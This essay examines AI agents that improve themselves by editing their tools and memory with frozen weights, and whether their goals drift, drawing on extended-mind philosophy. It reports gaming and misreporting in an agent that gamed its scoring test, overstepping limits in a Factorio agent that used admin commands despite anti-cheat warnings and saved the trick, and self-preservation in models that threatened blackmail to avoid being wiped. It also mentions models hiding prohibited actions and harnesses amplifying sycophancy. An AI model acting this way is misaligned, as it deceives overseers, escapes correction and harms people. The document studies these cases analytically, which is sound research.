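# AI systems that grow by building tools: where their goals sit and how to oversee the growth

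## How an AI system gains abilities while its weights stay fixed

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a trained neural network to choose and carry out actions, such as fixing a bug in a program or ordering parts for a factory. The network is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. People have mostly made agents more capable by training better networks, but they can also keep the same network and change the software around it. Since about 2023, researchers have built agents that make these software changes themselves. These agents write small programs, save the useful ones, keep notes on what went wrong, and edit the code that runs them. Such an agent can gain new abilities over several months while the numbers inside its network, called weights, stay the same.

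A company that trains a network can examine it before anyone uses it, but an agent that builds its own tools keeps changing after that examination. The people responsible for the agent therefore need to know where its goal is located (in the network, in the files the agent has accumulated, or in both together), whether the goal survives as the files accumulate, and who should check the new parts and when.

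### The model and what surrounds it

The *model* is the trained neural network. Its behaviour depends on its *weights*, the numbers set during training, and on the text it receives, the *prompt*. A model is *frozen* when its weights no longer change. A frozen model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so other software has to store a record of Monday's events and put it into Tuesday's prompt if the model is to take account of them.

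That other software is the *harness*, which some authors call the scaffold. The harness is everything around the model that turns it into an agent, including the prompts, the control code that calls the model repeatedly until a task is finished, and the *tools*, which are programs the model can call. To call a tool, the model writes a text request in an agreed format; the harness recognises the request, runs the program and pastes the output into the next prompt. The harness also holds *memory* (stored facts and records from earlier work) and *skills* (stored procedures, in text or code, that the agent reuses in later tasks). Many agents also have a *controller file*, a text file of standing instructions that the model reads at every step.

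*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses Donald Norman's work on how people use objects to think to explain why stored memory and skills help a model even though the network itself is no cleverer. A shopping list replaces the hard job of recalling with the easy job of reading, without enlarging anyone's memory. Similarly, stored memory lets a model look up what it would otherwise have to reconstruct, and a stored skill spares it from working out a long procedure each time and risking new errors.

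Suppose a manufacturer gives a purchasing agent a single instruction, to secure reliable supplies of parts. In the first weeks, the agent handles every order from scratch. It searches the catalogues, asks for quotes, reads the delivery records and picks a supplier. This is slow, and because nearly all the suppliers on the firm's list deliver on time, the agent usually chooses by price. It therefore writes a script that collects the quotes and ranks the suppliers by price, saves it as a skill and reuses it for months.

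Now write the agent as a pair, A = (M, C), where M is the frozen model and C is the harness. Saving the script is one update:

(M, C) → (M, C′)

Here C′ is the old harness plus one file. M is the same on both sides. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness*, use nearly the same notation and add a rule for how the change comes about. Simplified a little, and with C for their H, it reads:

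C(t+1) = U(M, C(t), E(t))

E(t) is the evidence from round t, such as logs and scores, and U is the process that turns this evidence into a revised harness. M appears on the right-hand side because the frozen model also writes the revision. In Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment, the model edits through a separate coding program that never changes, so improving C does not improve its editing. Other systems lack this separation.

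*PACE* (2026), a method for improving agents built on small models, states that once the model's parameters are fixed, every gain in performance has to come from the prompt and the control logic. The same is true of losses, and should be true of any change in what the agent tends to bring about. But a frozen M still responds differently to different text, and C determines which text it gets, so this does not yet tell us where the goal is.

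### The improvement loop

The purchasing agent changed its harness once, informally, whereas research systems change theirs in repeated cycles. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) describes a clear example, because one frozen model both performs the tasks and edits the harness. In each cycle, the model attempts tasks through the current harness, then uses that same harness to read the records and make its edits.

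The cycle starts when Xu's agent attempts 60 tasks from five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), ranging from command-line work to dealing with a bank's customers. An outer program saves the complete record, including every reply and command, the output, the score and the grader's comments.

The failures then need a diagnosis, which is difficult because an agent can fail through a fault in the harness or because the model doesn't know enough. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a way to tell these apart. The harness is at fault if the model's written reasoning names the right fix but the run still fails because the editing tool rejected the format or the harness dropped an early instruction to save space. If every tool worked, the model was given the relevant information, and all attempts still got the substance wrong, editing the harness won't help.

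Next, the model proposes a change by rewriting source code. Xu caps the lines the model may add at 500 in the first round, decreasing to 100 in the fifth. In earlier trials without a cap, the harness filled up with rules that fitted only individual tasks.

Last come the test and the decision. Call the proposed harness C* and let G be the test:

C(t+1) = C* if C* passes G; otherwise C(t+1) = C(t)

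The outcome depends heavily on what G requires. Xu's version requires little more than that the new harness runs and stays within the line budget, and it never compares the new version's scores with the old one's. Under this version, GPT-5.6 Luna, the weaker of the two OpenAI models in the study, made its harness worse. In the first round, Luna added code that deletes old messages when the record of a task grows too long. The deletions removed information that the model needed, so its runs got longer. Luna treated the longer runs as a sign of useless repetition and over three more rounds cut the retained history from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Each cut looked sensible but made the problem worse. In tasks with a customer, the code also deleted the customer's requests. The share of runs that hit the time limit rose from 6% to 31%, and the final harness scored 9.23 points below the 49-line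 program that Luna had started from.

A stricter G would have rejected these versions. Shah and Kathrotia's framework, for example, accepts a new version only if it does no worse on tasks that weren't used in the diagnosis. Without such a rule, models seem to rarely discard a revision. Lehmann and Vahdati told their models that they could keep the existing harness, but the models changed it in all 54 revisions, by at least 84 lines each time. Simply picking the version with the best score on the practice games would have restored the original harness in nine of the 27 runs.

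The price-ranking script would pass most tests of this kind. It runs, fetches the right quotes and sorts them correctly. When tested on orders from the past few months, it picks suppliers who delivered on time.

### What the agent may rewrite

Agents have gained control over more and more of C. Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues published in 2023, played the video game Minecraft by writing short programs and saved the working ones in a library for reuse. It added to this library but did not change its prompts or control code, which people had written.

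The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, modifies its own source code. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as a population of coding agents that propose and test changes to themselves, with the best variants surviving to produce more. One variant gamed the test that scored it. Xu describes a later step, Live-SWE-agent, as starting with only a command line and writing new tools while it solves a problem.

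The systems of 2026 differ mainly in how much of the harness the agent can change. In PILOT (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *PILOT in the Loop*), one copy of the model supervises others. The supervisor can redirect a worker in mid-task, and it records procedures and recurring mistakes as skills and memory that every later worker loads. In Prime Agent, an open-source harness from the company Prime Intellect, the agent can create, change and delete skills, memories, notes that supplement its prompt, and descriptions of the helper agents it may call on (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Prime Agent*). The harness stores each edit as a version so that someone can undo it, and the agent cannot change the base prompt. *Prime Agent* defines self-improvement as turning the record of past work into stored harness state that changes later behaviour while the weights stay fixed.

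Xu goes further and lets the agent edit all of its source code, including the system prompt, except for the interface that calls the model and runs its commands, and for the checks on new versions. Hyperagents, another system from 2026, also lets the agent change the procedure it uses to edit itself.

The agents in Xu's study did little that was exotic with this freedom. All four models made the same early repairs: they cut overlong outputs, put time limits on commands and shortened old history. None of them built skills, memory or helper agents, although the instructions mentioned these as possibilities. The permission still matters for the question of goals, because an agent in Xu's set-up can change the text that states its purpose, which Voyager could not do.

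### How much agents gain with the model held fixed

Xiao and colleagues tested PILOT with two frozen models, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. After an initial pass, the agent went through the whole set 20 more times. It got no scores while it was working, but after each pass the harness kept only the skills and memory from successful runs. The success rate rose from 66.3% to a best of 80.9% with GLM-5.1, a gain of about 13 tasks, and from 68.5% to the same 80.9% with Kimi-K2.6. The agent's skill library grew from 62 skills to 83 with GLM-5.1 and from 50 to 81 with Kimi-K2.6. The average amount of text it produced per task fell by 42.9% with GLM-5.1 and 47.4% with Kimi-K2.6.

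These gains are real, but they were measured on the same tasks in every pass, so a skill that the agent wrote while solving a task was available when that task came up again. The final figures are also the best of many passes, and picking the best of many noisy measurements tends to overstate performance. Xiao and colleagues scored two other harnesses in the same way, with GLM-5.1 and the same starting library. Those harnesses gained 7.9 and 2.3 points, so luck and repetition alone do not seem to explain PILOT's gain. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. In a separate test with no stored experience, PILOT scored 71.9% with GLM-5.1, and the gain measured from there is nine points, though the comparison is rough because that test used somewhat different instructions. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports an improvement of similar size on the same benchmark, from 69.7 to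 77.0 with the model unchanged.

The most striking result is Prime Agent's score on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small grid games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score rewards finishing levels and penalises using more moves than people needed. *Claude Opus 5* (2026), a results page from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, lists a score of 30.16% for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5. The same model scored 95.5% inside Prime Agent, according to Karten, Zhang and Thomas's launch post for the system.

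People built Prime Agent, and those 65 points do not separate their work from what the agent added as it played, so they are not a measure of self-improvement. The baseline is also very low because of how the benchmark is designed. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the official harness is deliberately generic and has no tools; the company got its own GPT-5.6 Sol to 38.3% by letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history. The games probably differ too, since ARC Prize takes its official scores from games it holds back, while outside teams report on the public ones. Prime Agent is also not alone near the top, since NVIDIA reports a perfect score on all 25 public games with a harness called AVO. Karten and colleagues themselves write that the official scores put their result in context and do not isolate a causal effect of the harness.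 The comparison does establish that a frozen model's score can depend greatly on C, whoever wrote it.

Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment is a better guide to what models achieve when they write C themselves. Each model started from a nearly empty code repository and built its own harness for ARC-AGI-3. It played five practice games, studied the logs and revised the code, then repeated the process once. The researchers measured the result on twenty other games that played no part in the revisions. Over 27 independent runs, the practice score rose by an average of 8.42 points, but the score on the other games rose by only 2.80, with a 95% interval from −1.44 to 7.35, so the average benefit may be zero. Individual harnesses changed much more, in both directions. One rose from 29.24 to 53.56, and another fell from 43.95 to 21.99. Some of this variation is noise, since the score of a single unchanged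 harness had a standard deviation of about four points over ten runs.

In the same study, the harnesses Opus 5 built for itself averaged 39.95 after two revisions, although the model has scored 100 on every public game with a harness developed under human direction. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra built harnesses that scored between 92.6 and 97.6, but it hardly needed them, since it reaches 99.9 on the official leaderboard with a simple harness that preserves its reasoning. Two revisions are also very few, so the experiment is only weak evidence about an agent that revises itself for months.

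Xu's longer runs, which had five rounds and more varied tasks, produced modest gains for the stronger models. On tasks not used in the revisions, GLM-5.3 gained 5.26 points and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 4.95. Both then scored about as well as they did with harnesses that professional engineers had written for general use with them. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.93 points, which could be chance, and Luna's score fell, as described above.

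Hebbar and colleagues observe that changes to the harness mostly amount to "software-engineering hygiene": better parsing of the model's output, retries after a failed step, and dispatch, which means sending each tool request to the right program. Such changes rarely yield expert reasoning that the model could not have produced under some prompt. Much of Xu's evidence is consistent with this. Almost all of Sol's improvement came from runs that had previously crashed or run out of time. On one search benchmark that had played no part in the revisions, its score rose from 34 to 90, mainly because the new harness cut overlong search results that had been overflowing the model's input and ending its attempts at a task it could already do.

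The remark is too strong as a general rule, though, and some of the evidence against it comes from the SIA experiments themselves. Hebbar and colleagues had one model revise the harness of another, the frozen gpt-oss-120b, on a test that asks for the correct criminal charge, out of 191, for a Chinese court case. Harness changes alone raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%. The revised harness contained a conventional statistical classifier, which learns from labelled examples which strings of characters go with which label. The language model's weights stayed fixed, but the harness acquired learned numbers of its own, which is hard to call hygiene. In Xu's study, too, more than half of GLM-5.3's gain came from tasks that it had previously finished normally but answered incorrectly.

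SIA also trains the weights, which shows the limits of harness editing more clearly. Training raised the legal test score to 70.1%. On a second task, writing fast code for a graphics processor, harness changes gave a speed-up of 1.14 times, and adding training increased it to 14.02 times. On a third task, cleaning up noisy genetic data, harness changes brought the score to 0.241 before progress stalled. Training then brought it to 0.289, thanks to a step that rounds the estimates to whole numbers no smaller than zero. A harness could have contained this two-line step, but the harness-editing loop never produced it. This suggests that growth through harness editing is limited at least partly by what the frozen model generates, and less by what a harness can hold.

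### The goal people specify and the goal the system pursues

The word "goal" can refer to two different things. The *specified goal* is what the people responsible told the system to pursue. The *pursued goal* is the outcome that the system's behaviour in fact promotes across varied situations. *Goal stability* means that the pursued goal stays the same as the system's abilities and circumstances change. *Goal drift* is a gradual move of the pursued goal away from the specified one. A stable goal isn't necessarily a good one, since an agent can consistently pursue the wrong outcome from its first day.

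Karten and colleagues report a case in which an agent pursued a different goal from the one specified, and the harness preserved the difference. The agent was playing Factorio, a game about building a factory, when it discovered administrator commands that put resources straight into the machines, with no need to mine or transport them. It used the commands despite a recurring anti-cheating message, then saved the trick as a skill. Its weights did not change, but any later session that loaded the skill could use the shortcut without rediscovering it.

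The purchasing agent is a less obvious case because nobody cheats. Its specified goal is reliable supply. As long as every supplier delivers on time, an agent that cares about reliability places the same orders as one that cares about low prices, so inspecting the orders can't distinguish them. Suppose the cheapest supplier starts to ship late in the seventh month. If the agent notices and drops its price-ranking script, or adds delivery times to the ranking, then it was pursuing reliability all along and the script was a shortcut that no longer worked. If it keeps ordering from the top of the list month after month, the behaviour of the whole system promotes low prices, despite the instruction to secure reliable supply.

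Before the script existed, the agent read the delivery records each time it chose a supplier. The script replaced that step, so when the late shipments begin, the evidence may be in a database that the agent's routine no longer opens. The model would very likely rank reliability first if asked, but it receives a list of names and prices. Whether the agent's goal has changed, or it has the same goal and a bad tool, depends on whether the goal belongs to M alone or to M and C together.

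## The view that goals stay in the trained model

The simplest answer is that the goal belongs to M alone. Training gives a model its tendencies, such as helping the user or avoiding deception, and a tool only changes what the model can get done. Buying a car lets someone reach more shops without changing what they like to eat. So an agent that edits its harness but not its weights should gain abilities and keep its goals.

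Much of what a model tends to do comes from training, including tendencies that nobody intended. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example responses. In a contrived test, the model was willing to blackmail people, a tendency it had picked up largely from the older model that wrote the examples. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the examples did not remove the tendency, but having a different model write the responses did. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make such tendencies more common.

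A harness can also greatly change what a model achieves, as it did with Prime Agent. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) changed only the harness and found that the accuracy of one of Anthropic's Opus models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants, varied by as much as 28 percentage points. Such a difference gives little reason to think that the harness changed the model's goals.

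A defender can add that the frozen model writes the tools itself. If training has given it the goal of reliable supply, it will presumably write tools that serve that goal and drop those that stop serving it. Some philosophers would also support the view because they deny that objects outside a thinker can be parts of its mind.

Let g(M, C) stand for the goal that an agent with model M and harness C pursues. The view then says that for any two harnesses C and C′,

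g(M, C) = g(M, C′)

If this view is right, a model will pursue the same goals in every harness, though with varying success. A developer could then check the model's goals once, before release, and check only its abilities after later changes to the harness.

### A model in a maze

Checking the prediction requires a way to tell what an agent is pursuing. Success rates alone aren't enough, since an agent may fail for lack of skill. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, therefore examined both behaviour and the inside of the network. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published. They gave the model a maze drawn in text characters and told it to reach the square marked G in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time.

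About 97% of the agent's moves were the best available on the smallest mazes, 7 squares by 7, and about 79% were on the largest, 15 by 15. The researchers also reflected and rotated the mazes, or swapped the start with the goal, which changes the layout but not the difficulty. Performance did not change significantly, so the agent was evidently steering towards G and not following a habit such as drifting to the right.

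The agent pursued the goal less consistently when the maze contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, it picked up the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed, making the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

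Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned from its training text that keys in games bring progress, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. If they are right, the weights themselves steer the agent toward keys, which would support the view that goals stay in the trained model. But the prompt could also steer it toward keys, because the instructions for these mazes explain how keys work and stress that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door.

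The researchers used *probes* to look inside the network. As a network processes text, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate program that learns to predict a fact from these activations, such as whether a given square holds a wall. If it predicts well on new cases, the activations contain information about that fact.

The better of two kinds of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It was imprecise about walls, but its best estimates of the agent's and the goal's positions were each off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest mazes. Another probe predicted the agent's next move correctly 66% of the time from activations recorded just before the model gave its answer, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time from activations recorded before the model began to reason,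 compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

The decoded maps also helped explain some of the agent's errors. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the maze the probe reconstructed. This is consistent with an agent that heads for the goal but has an imprecise picture of where things are. Still, the real maze accounted for the agent's moves somewhat better than the reconstruction did, so the probe had not captured everything the model was using.

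A probe can only show that information is present. To find out whether the model acts on it, the researchers tried *activation patching*. They took pairs of small mazes that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, chosen so that no move was best in both. They ran the model on one maze and replaced some of its activations with those saved from a run on the other. If those activations determine the move, the model should choose one that suits the other maze.

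A network computes in a series of stages called layers. The researchers patched one layer at a time in 456 runs covering three layers, and the chosen move never changed. It changed only when they patched every layer at once, either at the text of the maze or just before the answer. Replacing everything the network has computed about the maze is close to giving it the other maze, so this change is only weak evidence of where the relevant information sits.

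So the experiment does not show whether the map that the probes read guides the agent's actions. Probes can detect information that a network never uses. But the agent may still use the map. The relevant information may be spread over many layers, as Arghal and colleagues think likely, and the unchanged layers could then outweigh a change to one.

Even if better patching methods established the causal link, they would show only how the network uses the location of G to choose its moves. The prompt supplied that location, along with the instruction to go there. The researchers did not vary the harness or tell the same model to stay away from G, so their results do not test whether the weights fix the goal.

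### The same model in different harnesses

Other researchers have compared harnesses directly, and their results are hard to reconcile with the view. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) scores models on verification support, which is roughly how much they help users check an answer. One harness raised the average score of Anthropic's Claude from 0.42 to 2.00 but left the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o unchanged at 0.33. The paper concludes that behaviour depends on the model and harness together, and cannot be inferred from testing the model alone.

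A defender of this view could say that helping people check answers is a means and not an end, and that the harness only prompted Claude to use that means. That reply is harder to make about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, because pleasing users and being right are different ends. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that harnesses make models more sycophantic. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that they can either increase or reduce sycophancy, so anyone using a harness to reduce it would have to tune the harness for each model. The same paper found that test format alone can change safety scores, so some of these shifts may reflect the format and not a change in the model's goals.

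### How far trained values carry

The values a model learns in training do not always hold in every setting, which weakens this view. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, a model with access to a company's email learns that an employee is about to wipe the model and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat without tools. That had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but it did not carry over to a model that could act through tools.

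The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faces a similar temptation and resists it. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour, averaged over three kinds of dilemma, only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

Kutasov and colleagues then matched that last result by training a model on a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The assistant takes no actions in these conversations and is under no threat, so the improvement carried over to a different situation. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader safety assessment. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the test, hardly ever blackmailed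 anyone, but it misbehaved in situations unlike its training far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Two smaller findings concern the harness. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse in one of the dilemmas when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. The weights were the same, so a word in the prompt changed how much of the safety training showed. The researchers also added descriptions of tools to some of the chat training, and behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster, even though the tools were useless for the task. They also varied the standing instructions in those chats more, so the tool descriptions may not explain all of the speed-up.

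Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gave a gloomier account on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally. Lindsey writes that alignment training, which is meant to give a model the intended values, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then the concern extended beyond fictional dilemmas. Lindsey also writes that Claude and other systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide prohibited actions.

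The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues had to search for data that generalised, and much of what they tried did not. Other results are similarly mixed. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewards a model for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. GPT-OSS-20B improved on subjects outside its training and became harder to corrupt with prompts that assign it a bad character, but the effect was much weaker in the other models tested.

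A self-evolving agent makes the problem worse, because its developer cannot train the model in harnesses that don't exist yet. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about harnesses that other companies build, since a model that learned to behave well in one harness may still behave badly in another. The purchasing agent's seventh-month harness also didn't exist when the model was trained.

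### The same weights under different instructions

The main difficulty for the view is that agents with the same weights can promote different outcomes, which can be shown without an experiment. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent, and both companies use the same model. The manufacturer has told its agent to secure reliable supplies, and the supplier has told its agent to sell old stock at the highest price it can get. The two agents will often work against each other, even though their weights are identical. If the pursued goal is what an agent's behaviour promotes, then g(M, C) and g(M, C′) differ, and the equation above is false.

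The usual reply is that the weights hold something more general than a particular goal, namely a disposition to adopt goals. Both agents do what their operators ask, so at bottom they want the same thing, and buying or selling is just how each goes about it. A lawyer who represents a tenant this week and a landlord the next has not changed character. The reply can be written as

g(M, C) = d(C)

where d is the disposition that training produced: a rule that takes whatever the harness supplies and settles what the agent will pursue. Freezing the weights freezes d.

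That is true, but it may be a weak claim, because any fixed program responds to the same input in the same way. A pocket calculator has a fixed disposition to add the numbers people type, but knowing this doesn't tell anyone what total is on the screen. Similarly, a fixed d doesn't determine the goal until someone specifies C.

The reply is stronger if d gives the same result across a wide range of harnesses on the most important matters. A model might refuse to blackmail anyone, or accept being shut down, whatever its instructions and tools. Its weights would then set firm limits on the goals it could adopt, and a developer could check those limits before release. Whether a given model has such limits is an empirical question. The work on Claude suggests that training can widen the range of settings in which they hold, but a change of name was enough to weaken them in Claude Sonnet 4.

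The goal of an agent that edits its own harness can change even if its disposition to follow instructions is perfectly stable. Some of the instructions in its prompt come from its own files, and Xu's agent could even rewrite the statement of its purpose. An agent could follow its instructions faithfully for six months and end up pursuing something its operators never asked for, because the instructions had changed. The reply therefore supports a claim about limits, but not the original claim that unchanged weights mean unchanged goals.

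### Where the view puts the purchasing agent's goal

On this view, the purchasing agent still wants reliable supplies in the seventh month, because its instruction and weights haven't changed. The price-ranking script is a bad tool, like a fuel gauge stuck on full. A driver who trusts the gauge can run out of petrol without wanting to stop. But as long as the script keeps the late deliveries out of the prompt, the model's preference for reliability has no effect on the orders.

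On this view, the model should stop choosing by price alone if someone puts the record of late deliveries into the prompt, which is testable. If it does stop, repairing the script is enough and nobody needs to retrain the model. If it still orders from the cheapest supplier, then on this view either reliability was never the model's goal or the model can't work out what the record implies.

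## The view that goals belong to the agent together with its tools

A second view counts tools like the price-ranking script as parts of the agent, much as a person's memories are parts of the person. The agent wrote the script and has used it for months to choose suppliers, whereas calling it a faulty gauge treats it as equipment that the agent happens to use. On the second view, the goal belongs to M and C together, so g(M, C) and g(M, C′) can differ even though M is the same in both.

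Nobody would say this of everything in the harness, which also contains code for formatting dates. The view therefore needs a rule that picks out the part of C that matters. Call that part K. The view then says that if C and C′ have the same K,

g(M, C) = g(M, C′)

and that a change to K can change the goal. Most of the work on such a rule concerns people, and much of it goes back to a thought experiment about a man with a notebook.

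### Otto and his notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, begin with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about a second to turn a shape in their imagination, but only about 300 milliseconds to turn it on the screen with a button, including the time to select the button. They often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. If a player had a brain implant that turned shapes as fast as the button does, most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently. They generalise this into the *parity principle*, which holds that if we would count a process as thinking when it happened inside the head, we should also count it when it happens outside.

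Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They add a twin of Otto whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street. The twins are identical from the skin inwards but walk to different streets, so the difference between their beliefs lies in the notebooks.

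The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* calls this vehicle externalism, a claim about which physical things carry a thought. An older kind of externalism is only the claim that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings.

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

1. Constant use: he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
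2. Easy access: he can get at the information without difficulty.
3. Automatic trust: he accepts what he reads as soon as he reads it.
4. Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They call the first three crucial and doubt the fourth, because people may pick up some beliefs without consciously accepting them. They also allow for borderline cases with no definite answer.

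### Objections

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reply with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The joke illustrates what they take to be a basic confusion, since a pencil can interact closely with a thinker without being part of anyone's mind. On their view, what goes on inside the object also matters. In *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited*, Aizawa (2012) grants that philosophers widely recognise the simplest arguments of this form as fallacious, but still finds them throughout the literature.

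Clark answered the charge in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), and the joke does seem to fail as an objection. Otto's notebook could be part of a system that has beliefs without having any itself, just as no single neuron believes that 2 + 2 = 4 in a person who does. Adams and Aizawa can still fairly demand an account of when a closely connected thing becomes a part. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Maher deny that the main argument commits the fallacy, but they take this demand seriously. They answer that the whole system has to take responsibility for what it represents. Applied to the purchasing agent, this suggests that an agent that went back and corrected its script after a run of late deliveries would have a better claim to count the script as part of itself than one that never opened the file again.

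Robert Rupert defends a more conservative account, on which the mind relies on its surroundings without including them. *Location, location, location* (Vold, 2017) similarly describes the traditional position as the view that thinking may depend heavily on things outside the brain but does not consist of them. On this account, Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook until he looks it up, and then he believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers anticipated this explanation and objected that it adds an unnecessary step. They argued that we don't explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory, so we shouldn't explain Otto's by his beliefs about his notebook.

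A software agent's log shows the extra step, in which the model requests a file and the harness pastes it in. That doesn't settle the matter, since a sufficiently detailed record of Inga's brain would show steps too. Kirchhoff, in *Extended cognition and constitution*, describes this as an impasse over how finely to describe the job that a memory does. The notebook and Inga's memory do the same job only when that job is described loosely. Rupert's account makes less practical difference than one might expect, because everyone in this debate agrees that changing what is in the notebook changes where Otto goes.

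Another worry is that the mind would expand without limit. Someone who always carries a phone book, and never makes a call without it, uses it constantly, consults it easily and trusts it. By the first three conditions, this person would believe every listing in it. The fourth condition would exclude the phone book, since nobody has consciously accepted all those numbers. But Harris (2019), in *Whose (Extended) Mind Is It, Anyway?*, points out that this creates a dilemma, because many ordinary beliefs would fail the fourth condition too. A defender who insists on it therefore holds notebooks to a stricter standard than brains, which the parity principle forbids.

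Harris avoids the dilemma by asking who holds the extended belief. He borrows from Aizawa the case of Otis, a student who copies his chemistry textbook onto cards and reads from them in the exam. Otis does not seem to know chemistry, but Harris suggests that the larger system of Otis and his cards may. In the same way, he attributes the belief about 53rd Street to a larger agent, Otto+, made up of Otto and the notebook. Otto himself still has a poor memory, because the notebook compensates for his Alzheimer's disease without curing it. Harris compares the case to a ship's navigation team, which can have states of mind that belong to none of its members.

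This version suits software better than it suits people. Engineers already distinguish the model M from the agent (M, C), whereas it sounds odd to say that a second agent comes into being when Otto picks up his notebook. On Harris's version, the model could favour reliability when asked while the agent pursues low prices, without contradiction, because the model and the agent are different subjects. But the version doesn't provide the rule for K. Harris isn't worried about bloat because he doesn't mind if the larger system has a huge number of beliefs, but someone who wants to know which files could change an agent's goal still needs such a rule.

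### The centre of a software agent

In later work, Clark describes human cognition as centred on the organism but not confined to it. Vold, in *The What And Where Of Mental States*, similarly describes the thesis as locating minds mainly in the brain and body but sometimes extending them into other objects. The notebook is part of Otto's mind because he carries it, writes in it and consults it when he needs something. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark applies the idea to people who work with AI and argues that building hybrid thinking systems is part of human nature. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to the subject of goals. They coin "midtended" for cases between a person's own intentions and ordinary extension, because a generative system helps shape what the person creates.

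All these cases have a human being at the centre. An AI agent has no organism to fill that role, and it isn't obvious what should. The model is the natural candidate, but it can't call anything until the harness has called it.

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, ran into this problem with a system they built. They put the text of 58 of Clark's publications into a database, connected it to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and called the result Digital Andy. When a user asks a question, an app searches the database, adds the closest passages to the prompt and sends the prompt to the model. The parallel with Otto looks good at first. Smart and colleagues even dismiss the objection that the model already knew a good deal about Clark's work. They argue that Inga could use a notebook too, and that it would still guide her actions even if she could have remembered the address.

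Smart and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Digital Andy probably does not have an extended mind, because Otto decides to open his notebook, while Digital Andy's model just receives whatever the app has fetched. They add that the way information flows would equally well justify calling the model a part of the app. This conclusion is the lead author's, and according to a footnote, the three do not all agree on how much this matters. They think systems whose model chooses when to search come much closer to Otto, and most current agents can do this.

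Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, propose a different test, based first on speed. They read constant use and easy access partly as limits on delay. Suppose that lookups may take up a share β of an agent's running time, that one step of the model's reasoning takes r seconds and that one lookup takes c seconds. The number of lookups the agent can afford per step is then

f = β/(1 − β) × r/c

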